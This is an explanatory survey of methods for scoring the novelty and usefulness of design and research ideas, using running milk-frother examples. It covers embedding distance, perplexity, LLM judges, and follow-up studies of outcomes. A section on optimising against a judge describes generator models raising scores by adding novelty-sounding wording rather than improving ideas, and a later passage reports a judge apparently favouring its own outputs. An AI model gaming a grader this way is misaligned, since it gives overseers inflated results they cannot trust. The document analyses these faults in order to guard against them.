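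Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, could capture surprise without a separate comparison set, because the model's training data serves as one. An idea unlike anything in that data might contain improbable words. But perplexity averages over the whole text, so it may barely change when the new part of an idea is a single word.

If every word in a 50-word description of a whisk frother has a probability of 0.5, the description's perplexity is 2.00. Changing the idea by replacing one word with "ultrasonic", which has a probability of 0.01, raises perplexity to 2.16. Keeping the whisk but describing it clumsily, with ten words that each have a probability of 0.1, raises it to 2.76. A novelty score based on perplexity would therefore be higher for the clumsy description of the whisk than for the ultrasonic idea, and higher still for a string of random words.

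Perplexity is also a risky way to compare people's ideas with models' ideas. Language models tend to write text that other language models assign high probability to, so their ideas may score as less novel than a student's regardless of content.

### The test with thousands of scientists

*Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation* points out that embedding distance has not been adequately validated as a measure of novelty, though researchers often treat it as reliable. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of this measure's reliability in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, later retitled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.

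The researchers collected 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each paper, a model extracted the background and the open question, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from this material, and the researchers invited the papers' authors to rate five of the hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 9.

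The instructions defined novelty as how far a hypothesis went beyond the material given to the model. The text scores compared hypotheses with that same material, so they were at least an attempt to measure the quality that the scientists rated.

Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one as more novel than the other, and checked how often each score picked the same one. Shared word pairs, shared word triples, embedding distance and perplexity all matched the scientist's choice close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

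Perplexity also had little or no correlation with the novelty ratings, although the perplexities from four different language models were highly correlated with each other. As with human panels, agreement among the models did not prove that perplexity measured novelty.

One scientist's ratings are noisy, so even an excellent score would get many pairs wrong. In a separate set of conference reviews, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers deserved the higher score only 61% of the time. But noise can explain only some of the text scores' errors. A language model trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel hypothesis in 62% to 63% of pairs, depending on the field, and a version trained only on biology reached 69% in that field. The trained model had the advantage of seeing the scientists' own hypotheses, but its results still show that the ratings contained a pattern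 the text scores didn't capture.

The choice of comparison text may explain part of the failure. Embedding distance from the background, which every hypothesis had to build on, was almost no help in judging novelty. But scientists gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own, with a drop of about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale for an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity.

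### Is 0.37 close to the limit?

Liu and colleagues got a better result with a much larger comparison set of 259,340 papers on AI. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model splits an idea into parts, such as the problem, the reasoning, the approach and the expected contribution.
2. For each part, a search finds the most similar problem, method or finding in the earlier papers, using a separate embedding model for each of these three categories.
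3. A formula averages the similarities, giving more weight to parts that connect many others, and subtracts the result from 1.

For 93 of the research ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average novelty ratings. Measuring only the distance to the closest paper gave correlations of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.33, depending on which of three embedding models was used. With only 93 ideas, the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.18 to 0.53, so the method's lead over the best simple method could be due to chance.

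Liu and colleagues argue that 0.37 is close to the practical upper limit. They reason that a method can't agree with an expert more than experts agree with one another, and agreement between individual experts was only 0.26 (Krippendorff's alpha).

This sets the limit too low. A perfect measure would have no errors of its own, so its correlation with one expert could reach √0.26, or 0.51, by the same square-root calculation as for the frother panels.

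The correlation of 0.37 is also with the experts' average scores, not their individual ones. Yu and colleagues estimate the reliability of those averages at 0.42, which limits the correlation any score can reach to about 0.65 (√0.42). A score that reaches 0.37 therefore captures about a third of the variation that the experts would agree on (0.37² / 0.42). GPT-5.2, prompted to rate the same ideas, reached 0.425, which also suggests that higher correlations than 0.37 are possible, though that difference could be due to chance too.

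The automatic score did about as well as one additional expert would, since that expert's ratings would have a correlation of about √(0.26 × 0.42), or 0.33, with an average of other experts' ratings. But a team can add more experts, whose errors partly cancel, while running the same formula again would mostly repeat the same errors.

Even this method can overrate an old idea described in new words, as one of those errors shows. A proposal used "probabilistic opinion pooling" to combine conflicting answers to a question. Statisticians have long known the technique as "linear opinion pooling", but the search did not match the two names. The method gave the idea 9.79 for novelty, while the experts, who recognised a known technique in a new setting, gave it an average of 5.67 out of 10.

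### An engineering case

In *iDesignGPT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues used both embedding distance and experts to evaluate a design tool that guides several AI agents through methods such as brainstorming and TRIZ. (They are a different team from the one behind the 0.37 result.) They tried the tool on six public design challenges from organisations including NASA and the US Department of Energy.

One study measured novelty as the distance between a tool's later solutions and its initial ones, using Sentence-BERT, a common embedding model. This does not measure whether anyone else had already thought of a solution. If the tool had started with an ultrasonic frother and then proposed an ordinary whisk, the whisk would have scored well.

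Separately, three design experts rated the final designs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including novelty compared with existing solutions. When their scores differed widely, two more experts joined them to reassess and discuss the design.

The study's supplementary notes describe both procedures but no test of whether their results agree. Agreement would be hard to interpret, because the expert ratings and the formula's scores covered different stages of the work and used different comparison sets. A proper test would have experts rate the same solutions that the formula scored, measure distance from existing products, and include more than six designs. The abstract of *iDesignGPT* presents the novelty metric as an aid to decisions about concepts, but an engineer would need the results of such a test before relying on the metric.

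### Why these scores miss usefulness

These scores compare one text with another, or with a model's expectations about text. None uses information about foam, motors or buyers. For example, "a seal keeps milk out of the motor" and "a seal keeps milk in the motor" would get similar scores because they differ by only one or two words, but a frother built to the second description would soon break.

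Choosing more distant ideas may even mean choosing less useful ones. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. These ratings may partly reflect a bias towards familiar ideas. Still, a team that kept only the most distant hypotheses would probably have kept many that the scientists thought would fail.

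### Finding duplicates and flagging ideas to check

Text scores are more useful for finding ideas that are nearly the same. Bao and colleagues needed to remove background text that gave away the authors' hypotheses. To find a similarity threshold that would catch most rewordings of a hypothesis, they had GPT-4.1 reword 1,000 hypotheses in 20 ways each. A threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rewordings.

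This is a better way to set a limit than picking a round number, but it measures only how many duplicates the limit misses. The evaluator also needs to know how many different ideas the limit would wrongly merge. For frothers, an engineer could write pairs of ideas that differ in one decisive part, such as a whisk in one and a transducer in the other, and count how many pairs score above the limit. If many do, someone should look at each flagged pair before deleting anything. The limit has to be set again whenever the embedding model changes.

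Text distances are also useful for quickly finding each idea's closest match, which an expert panel needs when it scores novelty. With the match in hand, a judge can see whether the two ideas share a working principle or only similar wording. The judge couldn't tell this from a distance of 0.3 alone.

A close match is much stronger evidence of whether an idea is new than the lack of one. When Liu and colleagues tested their search on machine-learning papers, the first 30 results contained on average a third of the relevant earlier work, and the first 90 contained just under half. When a search finds no close match, someone has to read the idea to find out whether it is new, the search missed its predecessor, or the description makes no sense.

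## Language models as judges

Many teams now have a language model score each idea and give a reason. An LLM judge can use what it learned in training about motors, steam and kitchens, so teams can ask it to assess usefulness as well as novelty.

### Setting up a judge

A prompt for judging frother designs usually contains the design brief, the definition of one criterion, a scale and the idea. In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards and colleagues had the model describe the design, then justify a rating, then give the number.

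Rated examples in the prompt show the model what the experts value and how strict they are. Edwards and colleagues tried between one and 20 examples on a trial set of 50 designs, and nine worked best. Adding pictures of the example sketches to their written descriptions did not help, but including a picture of the sketch being judged did.

A judge can score each idea alone or choose the better of two. Models tend to favor the idea shown first, so the judge should see each pair in both orders. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht and colleagues) ran each pair three times in each order and took the majority verdict. An even split counted as a tie. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest judges, produced ties on up to 35% of pairs, depending on the set-up.

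Repeated runs average out random variation, but they can't remove a mistake the model makes every time. Using several models helps more, provided they make different mistakes.

Sternlicht and colleagues found that web search and longer reasoning helped little. Lowering the reasoning effort reduced accuracy by at most seven points and sometimes improved it. A GPT-5.6 judge that could search the literature without limit cost ten times as much as a Claude Opus 4.6 judge that received five abstracts, and did worse.

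### Five judges of frothers and phone holders

The most thorough engineering test is the one by Edwards and colleagues. They used 934 milk-frother sketches, rated by two experts and three trained novices, and 143 sketches of smartphone holders, rated by three experts. All ratings were on a six-point scale. The five judges were:

- GPT-4o with the sketch and no examples
- GPT-4o with nine examples and a text description of the design
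- GPT-4o with nine examples, the description and the sketch
- o1, a model that reasons before it answers, with the same material
- o3, a later reasoning model, also with the same material

The researchers took the nine examples from sketches that two experts had rated identically, choosing ones that covered the scale evenly. They then compared each judge with one expert at a time on nine tests. Five measured agreement (weighted kappa and ICC), average error, average difference and the spread of the differences. The other four checked whether the two raters ranked the sketches similarly and put the same ones at the top, whether their ratings differed significantly, and whether the average difference was reliably below one point.

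For most tests, a judge passed if its agreement with an expert was no more than 20% worse than the agreement between two experts. The table shows how many of the nine tests the o3 judge passed, averaged over three runs, and how many the human raters passed.

| Sketches and criterion | o3 with Expert 1 | o3 with Expert 2 | Other people with Expert 1 | Other people with Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
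| Frothers: creativity | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Frothers: uniqueness | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5 to 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Frothers: drawing quality | 4.3 | 8.7 | 2 to 5 | 8 |
| Frothers: usefulness | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1 to 3.3 | 1 to 2 |
| Phone holders: uniqueness | 3.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Phone holders: suitability for 3D printing | 5.0 | 7.3 | 9 | 9 |

For the frothers, the "other people" are the three novices. For the phone holders, they are the third expert.

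On creativity, the two experts' ratings differed by 1.26 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.21. In the one run with full published figures, o3's ratings differed from Expert 2's by an average of 1.08 points, with a rank correlation of 0.26, so o3 agreed with Expert 2 more closely than the two experts agreed with each other. It agreed slightly less closely with Expert 1, differing by 1.29 points on average with a rank correlation of 0.16.

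### Does a low baseline make passing easy?

For creativity, the experts' ICC was only 0.24, so a judge needed just 0.19 to pass. The limit for the average error was 1.51 points. If an expert's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 6, a rater who gave every sketch a 3 would have an average error of 1.5, which is within the limit.

Passing some of these tests means little. One novice's creativity ratings had an ICC of −0.05 with Expert 1's, so they contained no useful information about that expert's opinion. The novice still passed four of the nine tests, as many as o3 passed with the same expert. The test of whether two raters put the same sketches at the top was especially lenient. The two experts scored 0.58 with each other, and this novice scored 0.57 with Expert 1.

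The results for uniqueness are harder to dismiss. The frother ratings that Miller and colleagues analysed imply an ICC between single experts of about 0.55 for novelty and 0.60 for quality. The pass marks for uniqueness and usefulness were therefore probably similar, and both much higher than for creativity. The o1 judge passed an average of 7.3 or 8.7 tests on uniqueness, depending on the expert, but only 2.7 or 1.3 on usefulness. The judges do seem to have been better at recognizing what experts call unique than what they call useful.

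The phone holders allow a stricter check. The baseline pair, Experts 1 and 2, had an ICC of 0.43 for uniqueness in the run with full figures, but Experts 2 and 3 had 0.67. If Experts 2 and 3 had been the baseline, a judge would have needed an ICC of 0.54 to pass. The o3 judge had 0.55 with Expert 2 and would just have passed, while the other four judges would have failed.

Expert 1 gave the phone holders lower uniqueness scores than the other two experts did, and o3's scores matched Expert 1's poorly. Using such a model as a judge can hide a well-informed minority opinion, just as averaging a panel's scores can.

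The two frother experts agreed with each other most on usefulness, but all five judges did badly on it, mostly passing between one and four tests. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts judge usefulness by rules of thumb that a few examples can't convey. The trained novices did no better than the judges, which fits this explanation.

The low cost is still attractive. Edwards and colleagues estimate that paying an expert $200 an hour to rate 1,000 designs on one criterion would cost $833, while having the expert rate nine and o1 rate the rest would cost $181. The saving is smaller in practice, because someone has to rate many more than nine designs to find examples that two experts agree on and that cover the whole scale. The estimate also leaves out the human ratings needed to check the judge.

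### Yes-or-no questions

Zhang and colleagues tried to make judges more consistent by replacing the general question "how novel is this?" with a short procedure. The model first decides whether any existing product works the same way. If none does, it decides whether the new function applies to the whole product or only part of it. It then answers the same two questions about the product's structure, and a table converts the answers to a score from 0 to 6. The model answers four more yes-or-no questions to judge usefulness.

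The procedure was tested on 78 ideas for holding hot drinks, 37 from people and 41 from ChatGPT. Two design experts rated the ideas and settled their differences by discussion. Ten models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Llama, rated the same ideas with the procedure and with a basic prompt.

The models gave more similar scores when they used the procedure. The standard deviation of their scores for the same idea fell from 0.97 to 0.82 for novelty and from 0.95 to 0.88 for usefulness. Some of this modest gain may come from all the models using the same conversion table.

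Zhang and colleagues also report that most models matched the experts more often with the procedure. But they counted a match whenever both scores fell in the same band (0, 1 to 2, 3 to 4, or 5 to 6). The best result they mention for the basic prompt is just over 40 matches out of 78, from the small model Gemma 2. If the experts and a model each split the ideas evenly between the same two bands, chance alone would produce about 39 matches. A correlation between the experts' scores and the model's would have been much more informative.

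The questions are still useful to borrow because an engineer can easily find a wrong answer, but has nothing to check in a bare novelty score of 5. For example, if a judge answers that no product froths milk by ultrasound, the engineer can search for one.

### A judge inside a design program

The engineering results in *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) are less encouraging. The system uses topology optimization, in which software arranges a given amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. A designer asked for a phone stand and a beam that branch like trees. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changed the software's settings, and another, Gemma-3-27B, scored the branching from 1 to 5 using pictures of each result. The system revised each design four times, and the researchers repeated the process ten times for each product.

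Four people then rated the same pictures with the same instructions. For the phone stands, the kappa between the judge and the people was 0.14, while pairs of people had kappas between 0.24 and 0.58. For the beams, the kappa between the judge and the people was −0.06, slightly worse than chance, while pairs of people had kappas between 0.22 and 0.32.

The averages hid this almost completely. The judge's mean score for the beams was 3.00 and the people's was 2.97, so a researcher who compared only the means would have concluded that the judge was excellent.

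This test concerned the appearance of a shape, not novelty or usefulness, and Gemma-3-27B is a small model. The judges in all three engineering studies date from 2025 or earlier, so these studies can't show how well the best current models would judge a frother.

### Conflicting results on research ideas

Tests with newer models mostly use ideas for computer science research. They reach very different conclusions.

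*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports the most negative result. It compares research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers. Two experts and two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided which question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious.

| Rater | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the published paper's question | Tie |
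|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Gemini's verdicts matched Expert 1's on 22% of the pairs. Agreement was 28% to 40% for the other three combinations of a model and an expert, and 60% between the two experts.

Given how often each rater chose each side, chance would have produced about 18% agreement between Gemini and Expert 1, and about 50% between the two experts. The experts therefore agreed on individual pairs only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of about 0.2. But the table clearly shows that both experts favored the published questions and both models favored GPT-5.5's. A company that used either model to decide whether it still needs human inventors would probably get the wrong answer.

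*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* shows how much can depend on the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues collected machine-learning papers whose originality reviewers had praised or disputed. They added ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and assumed these were less novel than the praised papers. An expert who checked 30 pairs, each with a praised paper and a Claude idea, agreed every time. Six GPT and Claude models judged which idea in each pair was more novel.

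In one prompt, the researchers told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. When they removed that sentence and just asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The judge was therefore unstable even if some of the researchers' labels were wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

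Changing only the prompt also reversed an average of between a quarter and a third of the verdicts in comparisons of ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. It moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

The best and newest evidence in favor of LLM judges comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which three experts scored 72 proposals for AI research on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. The scores of GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the other judges described here, correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Weaker models agreed with the experts less, with correlations as low as 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Soundness, meaning whether the argument holds together, was the hardest quality for both experts and models to judge. It was also the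 only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

Whether a correlation of 0.59 is good depends on how it was calculated. If it is the average correlation with single experts, Astra did about as well as another expert would have. If it is the correlation with the average of the three experts' scores, a fourth expert would have done better, at about 0.67. The sample was also small, so for any one quality the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.41 to 0.72.

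These findings conflict less than they seem to. All 72 proposals in the InsightPro test came from Astra, so the correlation measures how well a judge orders ideas from one model. If a judge gave every machine-written idea one point too many, its correlation with experts on those ideas would not change, but it would unfairly favor the machine in any comparison with people. Sinhahajari and colleagues tested that kind of comparison. A judge may therefore rank a model's ideas well enough but still be unfit to decide whether they are better than the students' ideas.

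The tasks differed too. The InsightPro judges read whole proposals, while the research questions averaged about 25 words. Astra may simply be a better judge than the earlier models, but nobody has tested it on the pairs they got wrong.

### Known faults

LLM judges often give higher scores than human experts do. Without examples, GPT-4o rated the frothers' creativity 1.9 points higher than Expert 1 did and 1.7 points higher than Expert 2 did, on a six-point scale. Nine examples and a text description reduced these gaps to about 0.6 and 0.4. The difference also depends on the criterion. o3 gave the frothers higher scores than both experts did on creativity and usefulness, but lower scores on uniqueness.

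Very generous scores also do not distinguish between ideas. In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for how well they addressed a gap in earlier research.

Other judges bunch their scores in the middle. In the test by Stewart and colleagues, 89% of the judge's scores for the beams were between 2 and 4, while people were more willing to give a 1 or a 5. The most common combination was a 2 from a person and a 3 from the judge. When scores bunch, many ideas tie, which makes it hard to choose a shortlist. Having the judge compare ideas in pairs can help, as can describing what each score means.

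Judges may also reward an idea for sounding novel. The experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues said that many generated questions were worded like research gaps but were narrow and tied to one earlier paper. Similarly, a frother description could begin with "existing devices have overlooked the role of foam stability" when the idea is only a whisk with an extra coil.

When the researchers asked the same two models directly how closely each question was tied to its source, the models judged the published question less closely tied in 82% and 90% of the pairs. So the models could detect this weakness but did not count it against novelty, which makes it worthwhile to ask about specific weaknesses. Similarly, Sternlicht and colleagues found that every judge did worse on pairs with a generated idea when the prompt no longer warned against trivial combinations.

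Extra detail can also raise scores. Liu and colleagues had Astra expand short proposals into full plans while keeping the core idea fixed. For their best system, the average literature-novelty score from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 58.6 to 61.3 out of 100. This 2.7-point gain is larger than the system's 1.7-point lead over its closest competitor. Some of the gain may be deserved, because a fuller description makes differences from earlier work easier to see.

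A judge may also prefer its own ideas. None of these studies was designed to test this, but the InsightPro results hint at it. Averaged over the systems, Astra's scores for literature novelty were almost two points higher than Opus 5.5's for Astra's own ideas, and about two points lower for ideas from the other four models.

In one system, Chain-of-Ideas, Astra scored the ideas 52.8 when it had generated them itself and 47.4 when GLM-5.3-Flash had. Opus scored the same two sets 50.4 and 51.5. Astra may favor its own ideas, but the two judges may also just have valued different things, and Opus might have a bias of its own. Until someone runs a controlled test, it is safer to use a judge from a vendor whose models generated none of the ideas.

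### When a team optimises ideas against the judge

A judge's scores can be accurate enough to describe a pool of ideas but become misleading once a team uses them to improve the ideas. The mildest case is picking the top-scoring idea, because its score tends to overstate its quality, as it also does with a noisy human panel.

The problem gets worse when a model revises each idea until the score rises. Adding a paragraph about overlooked foam stability is easier than inventing a better frother, so if both raise the score, the model will tend to make the easier revision. The average score then rises with every round, although the frothers may not have improved.

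Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that generated their questions. Experts found the new questions broader, but Gemini's average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. A team that chose its prompt by that score would have mistakenly gone back to the narrower questions.

In the test by Stewart and colleagues, a judge's scores directly guided the revisions. In one run, the judge scored the final phone stand highest in the sequence, but the designer found it disordered and without the branching they had asked for. Feedback still helped overall, with at least one phone stand meeting the designer's request in six of ten runs, compared with one of ten when the revising model could see neither the pictures nor the history of earlier attempts. That comparison removed several kinds of feedback at once, so it doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

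A team that uses a language model judge to guide automatic revisions should reserve a second judge and some human raters for checking the results. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's level off, the revisions are probably exploiting a quirk of the first judge. The two judges may share a quirk, so only human ratings can show whether the ideas improved.

### Combining human and machine ratings

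Many teams check a judge against a few human ratings, decide that the agreement is good enough, and then use only the machine scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human ratings in the final result and using the machine scores to make them go further. Kim wrote for medical evaluations, but the method applies to any pool of ideas:

1. Have the judge score every idea.
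2. Choose some of the ideas at random and have people rate them.
3. Use those ideas to work out what human rating each machine score predicts.
4. Average the predicted ratings over the whole pool.
5. Add the average difference between the actual and predicted ratings in the human-rated sample.

The last step corrects for a judge that scores too high or too low. Suppose a team uses the judge's scores directly as predictions, and the scores average 4.9 for a model's frothers and 4.2 for the students'. In the random samples, people's ratings average 0.8 points below the judge's for the model's frothers and 0.1 below for the students'. Both corrected averages are 4.1, so the model's apparent lead came entirely from the judge's bias. The team has to sample and correct each source separately, because applying a single correction to the mixed pool would leave the 0.7-point gap unchanged.

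People must rate a random sample of the ideas. If they choose the ones that look interesting, the correction will be right only for ideas like those.

Kim also shows how to decide how many human ratings to collect. Let *n*\* be the number that the team would need without a judge, *N* the number of ideas that the judge scores, and *R*² the square of the correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the judge. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human ratings needed with the judge:

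*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − *R*²))

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. With 2,000 machine ratings and an *R*² of 0.70, it would need 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3) = 2,000/31, or 65 human ratings. The next table applies the formula to the correlations reported above, again with 2,000 machine ratings. It treats the rank correlations as ordinary ones, so the results are approximate.

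| Judge and task | Correlation with people | Human ratings needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, frother creativity, Expert 2 | 0.26 | 188 |
| o3, phone-holder uniqueness, Expert 2 | 0.55 | 144 |
| GPT-6 Astra, AI research proposals | 0.59 | 135 |
| Kim's example | 0.84 | 65 |

A judge that agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another therefore saves only about a third of the human ratings. Running it on more ideas saves few additional ratings, because the number needed never falls below *n*\* × (1 − *R*²), which is 130 for Astra. The formula also needs a correlation from a trial. As the correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.72, the number of human ratings needed falls from about 169 to 102. As with panel size, it is safer to plan for the larger number.

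Human ratings are most useful where the judge is weakest. In another of Kim's examples, a pool has two groups of 500 items, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total, whereas sampling both groups equally would take about 101. For frothers, a team might put familiar whisks in one group and unusual principles in the other, if a trial shows that the judge rates whisks more accurately. The saving is small, but the plan also has people rate more of the ideas that the judge is most likely to misjudge.

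Kim's method estimates averages, so it works for comparing two sources of ideas, but it doesn't make the judge's score for any single frother trustworthy. To choose which frothers to build, a team can use the judge to remove the lowest-scoring ideas, then have an expert panel rate the rest without seeing the judge's scores.

The panel should also rate a random sample of the ideas the judge rejects. Suppose the judge rejects 1,500 of 2,000 frother ideas, and the panel would have shortlisted two of 50 randomly chosen rejects. The best estimate is that the judge rejected about 60 good ideas, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from under ten to about 200. If most of the good rejects use unusual principles such as ultrasound, the team should send all such ideas straight to the panel.

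## Whether early judgements predict results

Agreement between a language model judge and a panel shows only that their opinions match. A harder test is to wait until someone has built or sold the ideas, then check whether the early scores predicted which ones succeeded. Such tests are rare because they take years or a lot of work.

### Household products that went on sale

Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, used original descriptions, final designs and sales figures from Quirky, a company that turned ideas from the public into household products. *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017) reports that the Quirky study covered 160 products, none of which the raters knew. Consumers rated the original descriptions for purchase intent, while experts in marketing and product development scored them on expected sales.

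Ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher sold at a rate about 50% higher. Experts' ratings also predicted sales, but less well, and they poorly predicted the number of units sold. Samples of 20 consumers were enough for reliable predictions across many products, but the average rating from 20 people is still imprecise for any single product.

Consumers' ratings of the raw ideas were a better predictor of how much people wanted the finished designs than that desire was of market results. So even a good forecast of what people will say about the final product leaves much of its commercial success uncertain.

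Quirky had selected all 160 products from more than 100 ideas a week and had managed to make every one. The data therefore can't show whether consumers would have spotted an idea that couldn't be manufactured. The experts knew about marketing and product development, so their weaker result is no reason to let consumers overrule engineers on technical questions.

### Inventions that engineers assessed

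The closest evidence for engineering comes from *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007), which studied a Canadian service that assessed inventions for a fee. The service's analysts, typically engineers, scored each invention on 37 criteria, such as functional performance and tooling cost, and searched databases for similar products. They spent five to seven hours on each invention and gave it a grade from A to E. Inventors could ignore the advice, so even rejected inventions could go on sale, and the researchers later phoned the inventors to find out which had.

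| Grade | Advice | Inventions, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Inventions, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | Collect more data first | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | Doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, the grades ranked the inventions well, although 103 of the 148 with an A, B or C failed to reach the market. In the second period, the analysts gave almost every invention a D. The published figures imply that 26 of the 40 inventions that reached the market had received a D. The analysts' overall accuracy for those years was 81%, lower than the 91% they would have achieved by predicting that every invention would fail.

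Some of the grades may also have caused the outcomes they predicted, a concern Åstebro and Koehler raise themselves. An inventor who pays for an assessment and gets a D may give up, which makes the grade look correct. Reaching the market is also a weak test of success, since the typical C invention that got there lost money.

### Research ideas that experts carried out

Neither study included ideas from a language model. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did, drawing on the earlier comparison between experts in natural language processing and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the ideas were for research on language models, mostly new ways of prompting them, and not engineering concepts.

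The researchers recruited 43 people with research experience, asked which topics they preferred, and randomly assigned each person an idea on a preferred topic. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 a model's idea, without knowing which. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know whether the ideas came from humans or a model, scored the papers and code from 1 to 10.

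| Criterion | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Model ideas: before | Model ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The human ideas had higher final scores on each criterion, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea is given one average score. The model's early advantage had disappeared, but 43 projects are too few to show whether the human ideas were better. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the fall, because the researchers assigned the ideas at random rather than picking those with high early scores.

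A better explanation is that the first reviewers assumed the ideas would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Buyers make the same assumption when they rate a frother that may not work. The second reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One of the model's ideas relied partly on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a quick search would have revealed.

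Early scores were also a poor guide to which individual ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. Noise accounts for some of this. The early novelty scores had an estimated reliability of 0.42. If the early and late average scores were both that reliable, they would correlate at only about 0.4 even if the underlying quality matched perfectly. With 24 model ideas, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from −0.25 to 0.54, so the early scores may have been useless or fairly good predictors.

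### Asking for a forecast

Asking judges to predict a result instead of rating an impression may not make them more accurate. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts 45 pairs of methods from published papers and asked which method in each pair had performed better. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Each expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

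A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 50%. An appliance company would need a similar record of past successes and failures to train a forecaster for frothers, and few companies have such a record.

An older model without special training can also do worse than people. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people were better than GPT-4o at judging whether advances in AI were feasible when both had the same evidence.

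### The ideas nobody builds

Companies normally build only the ideas that scored well, so they learn which of those ideas fail but not whether the ones they rejected would have worked.

If the researchers had followed only the Canadian B and C inventions from 1989–93, they might have concluded that the grades hardly mattered. Those inventions had success rates of 24% and 20%, but the rate for D inventions was 4%. In the later period, following only the recommended inventions would have missed most of the successes.

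A team can build a few rejected ideas to find good ones it missed. Suppose a panel rates 200 frother ideas, the team makes crude prototypes of the top 20, and eight work. The team then picks 20 of the other 180 at random and builds those with the same care.

- If eight of the rejects also work, the ratings did not help, and the reject pile probably contains about 72 workable frothers.
- If two work, the panel's favourites were four times as likely to work. There are still probably about 18 workable frothers among the rejects, although the true number could be anywhere from two to 57.

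The team has to choose the rejected ideas to test at random, not by an engineer's taste. It can add a few rejects on which the judges disagreed sharply, since errors are likely there, but should count them separately. A team that can test only five random rejects will learn something if one works, but if all five fail, as many as about half of all the rejects could still be workable.

Selecting an idea can itself affect its results. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied grants to small energy-technology firms. Officials ranked the proposals in each competition, which averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, because the two groups were similar beforehand. A first grant of up to $150,000 increased a firm's later patent count, weighted by citations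 from other patents, by about 250%.

Anyone who compared winners with losers would have credited much of this effect to the officials' foresight. The frother team can avoid this mistake by giving every prototype the same budget and hiding its score from its builders.

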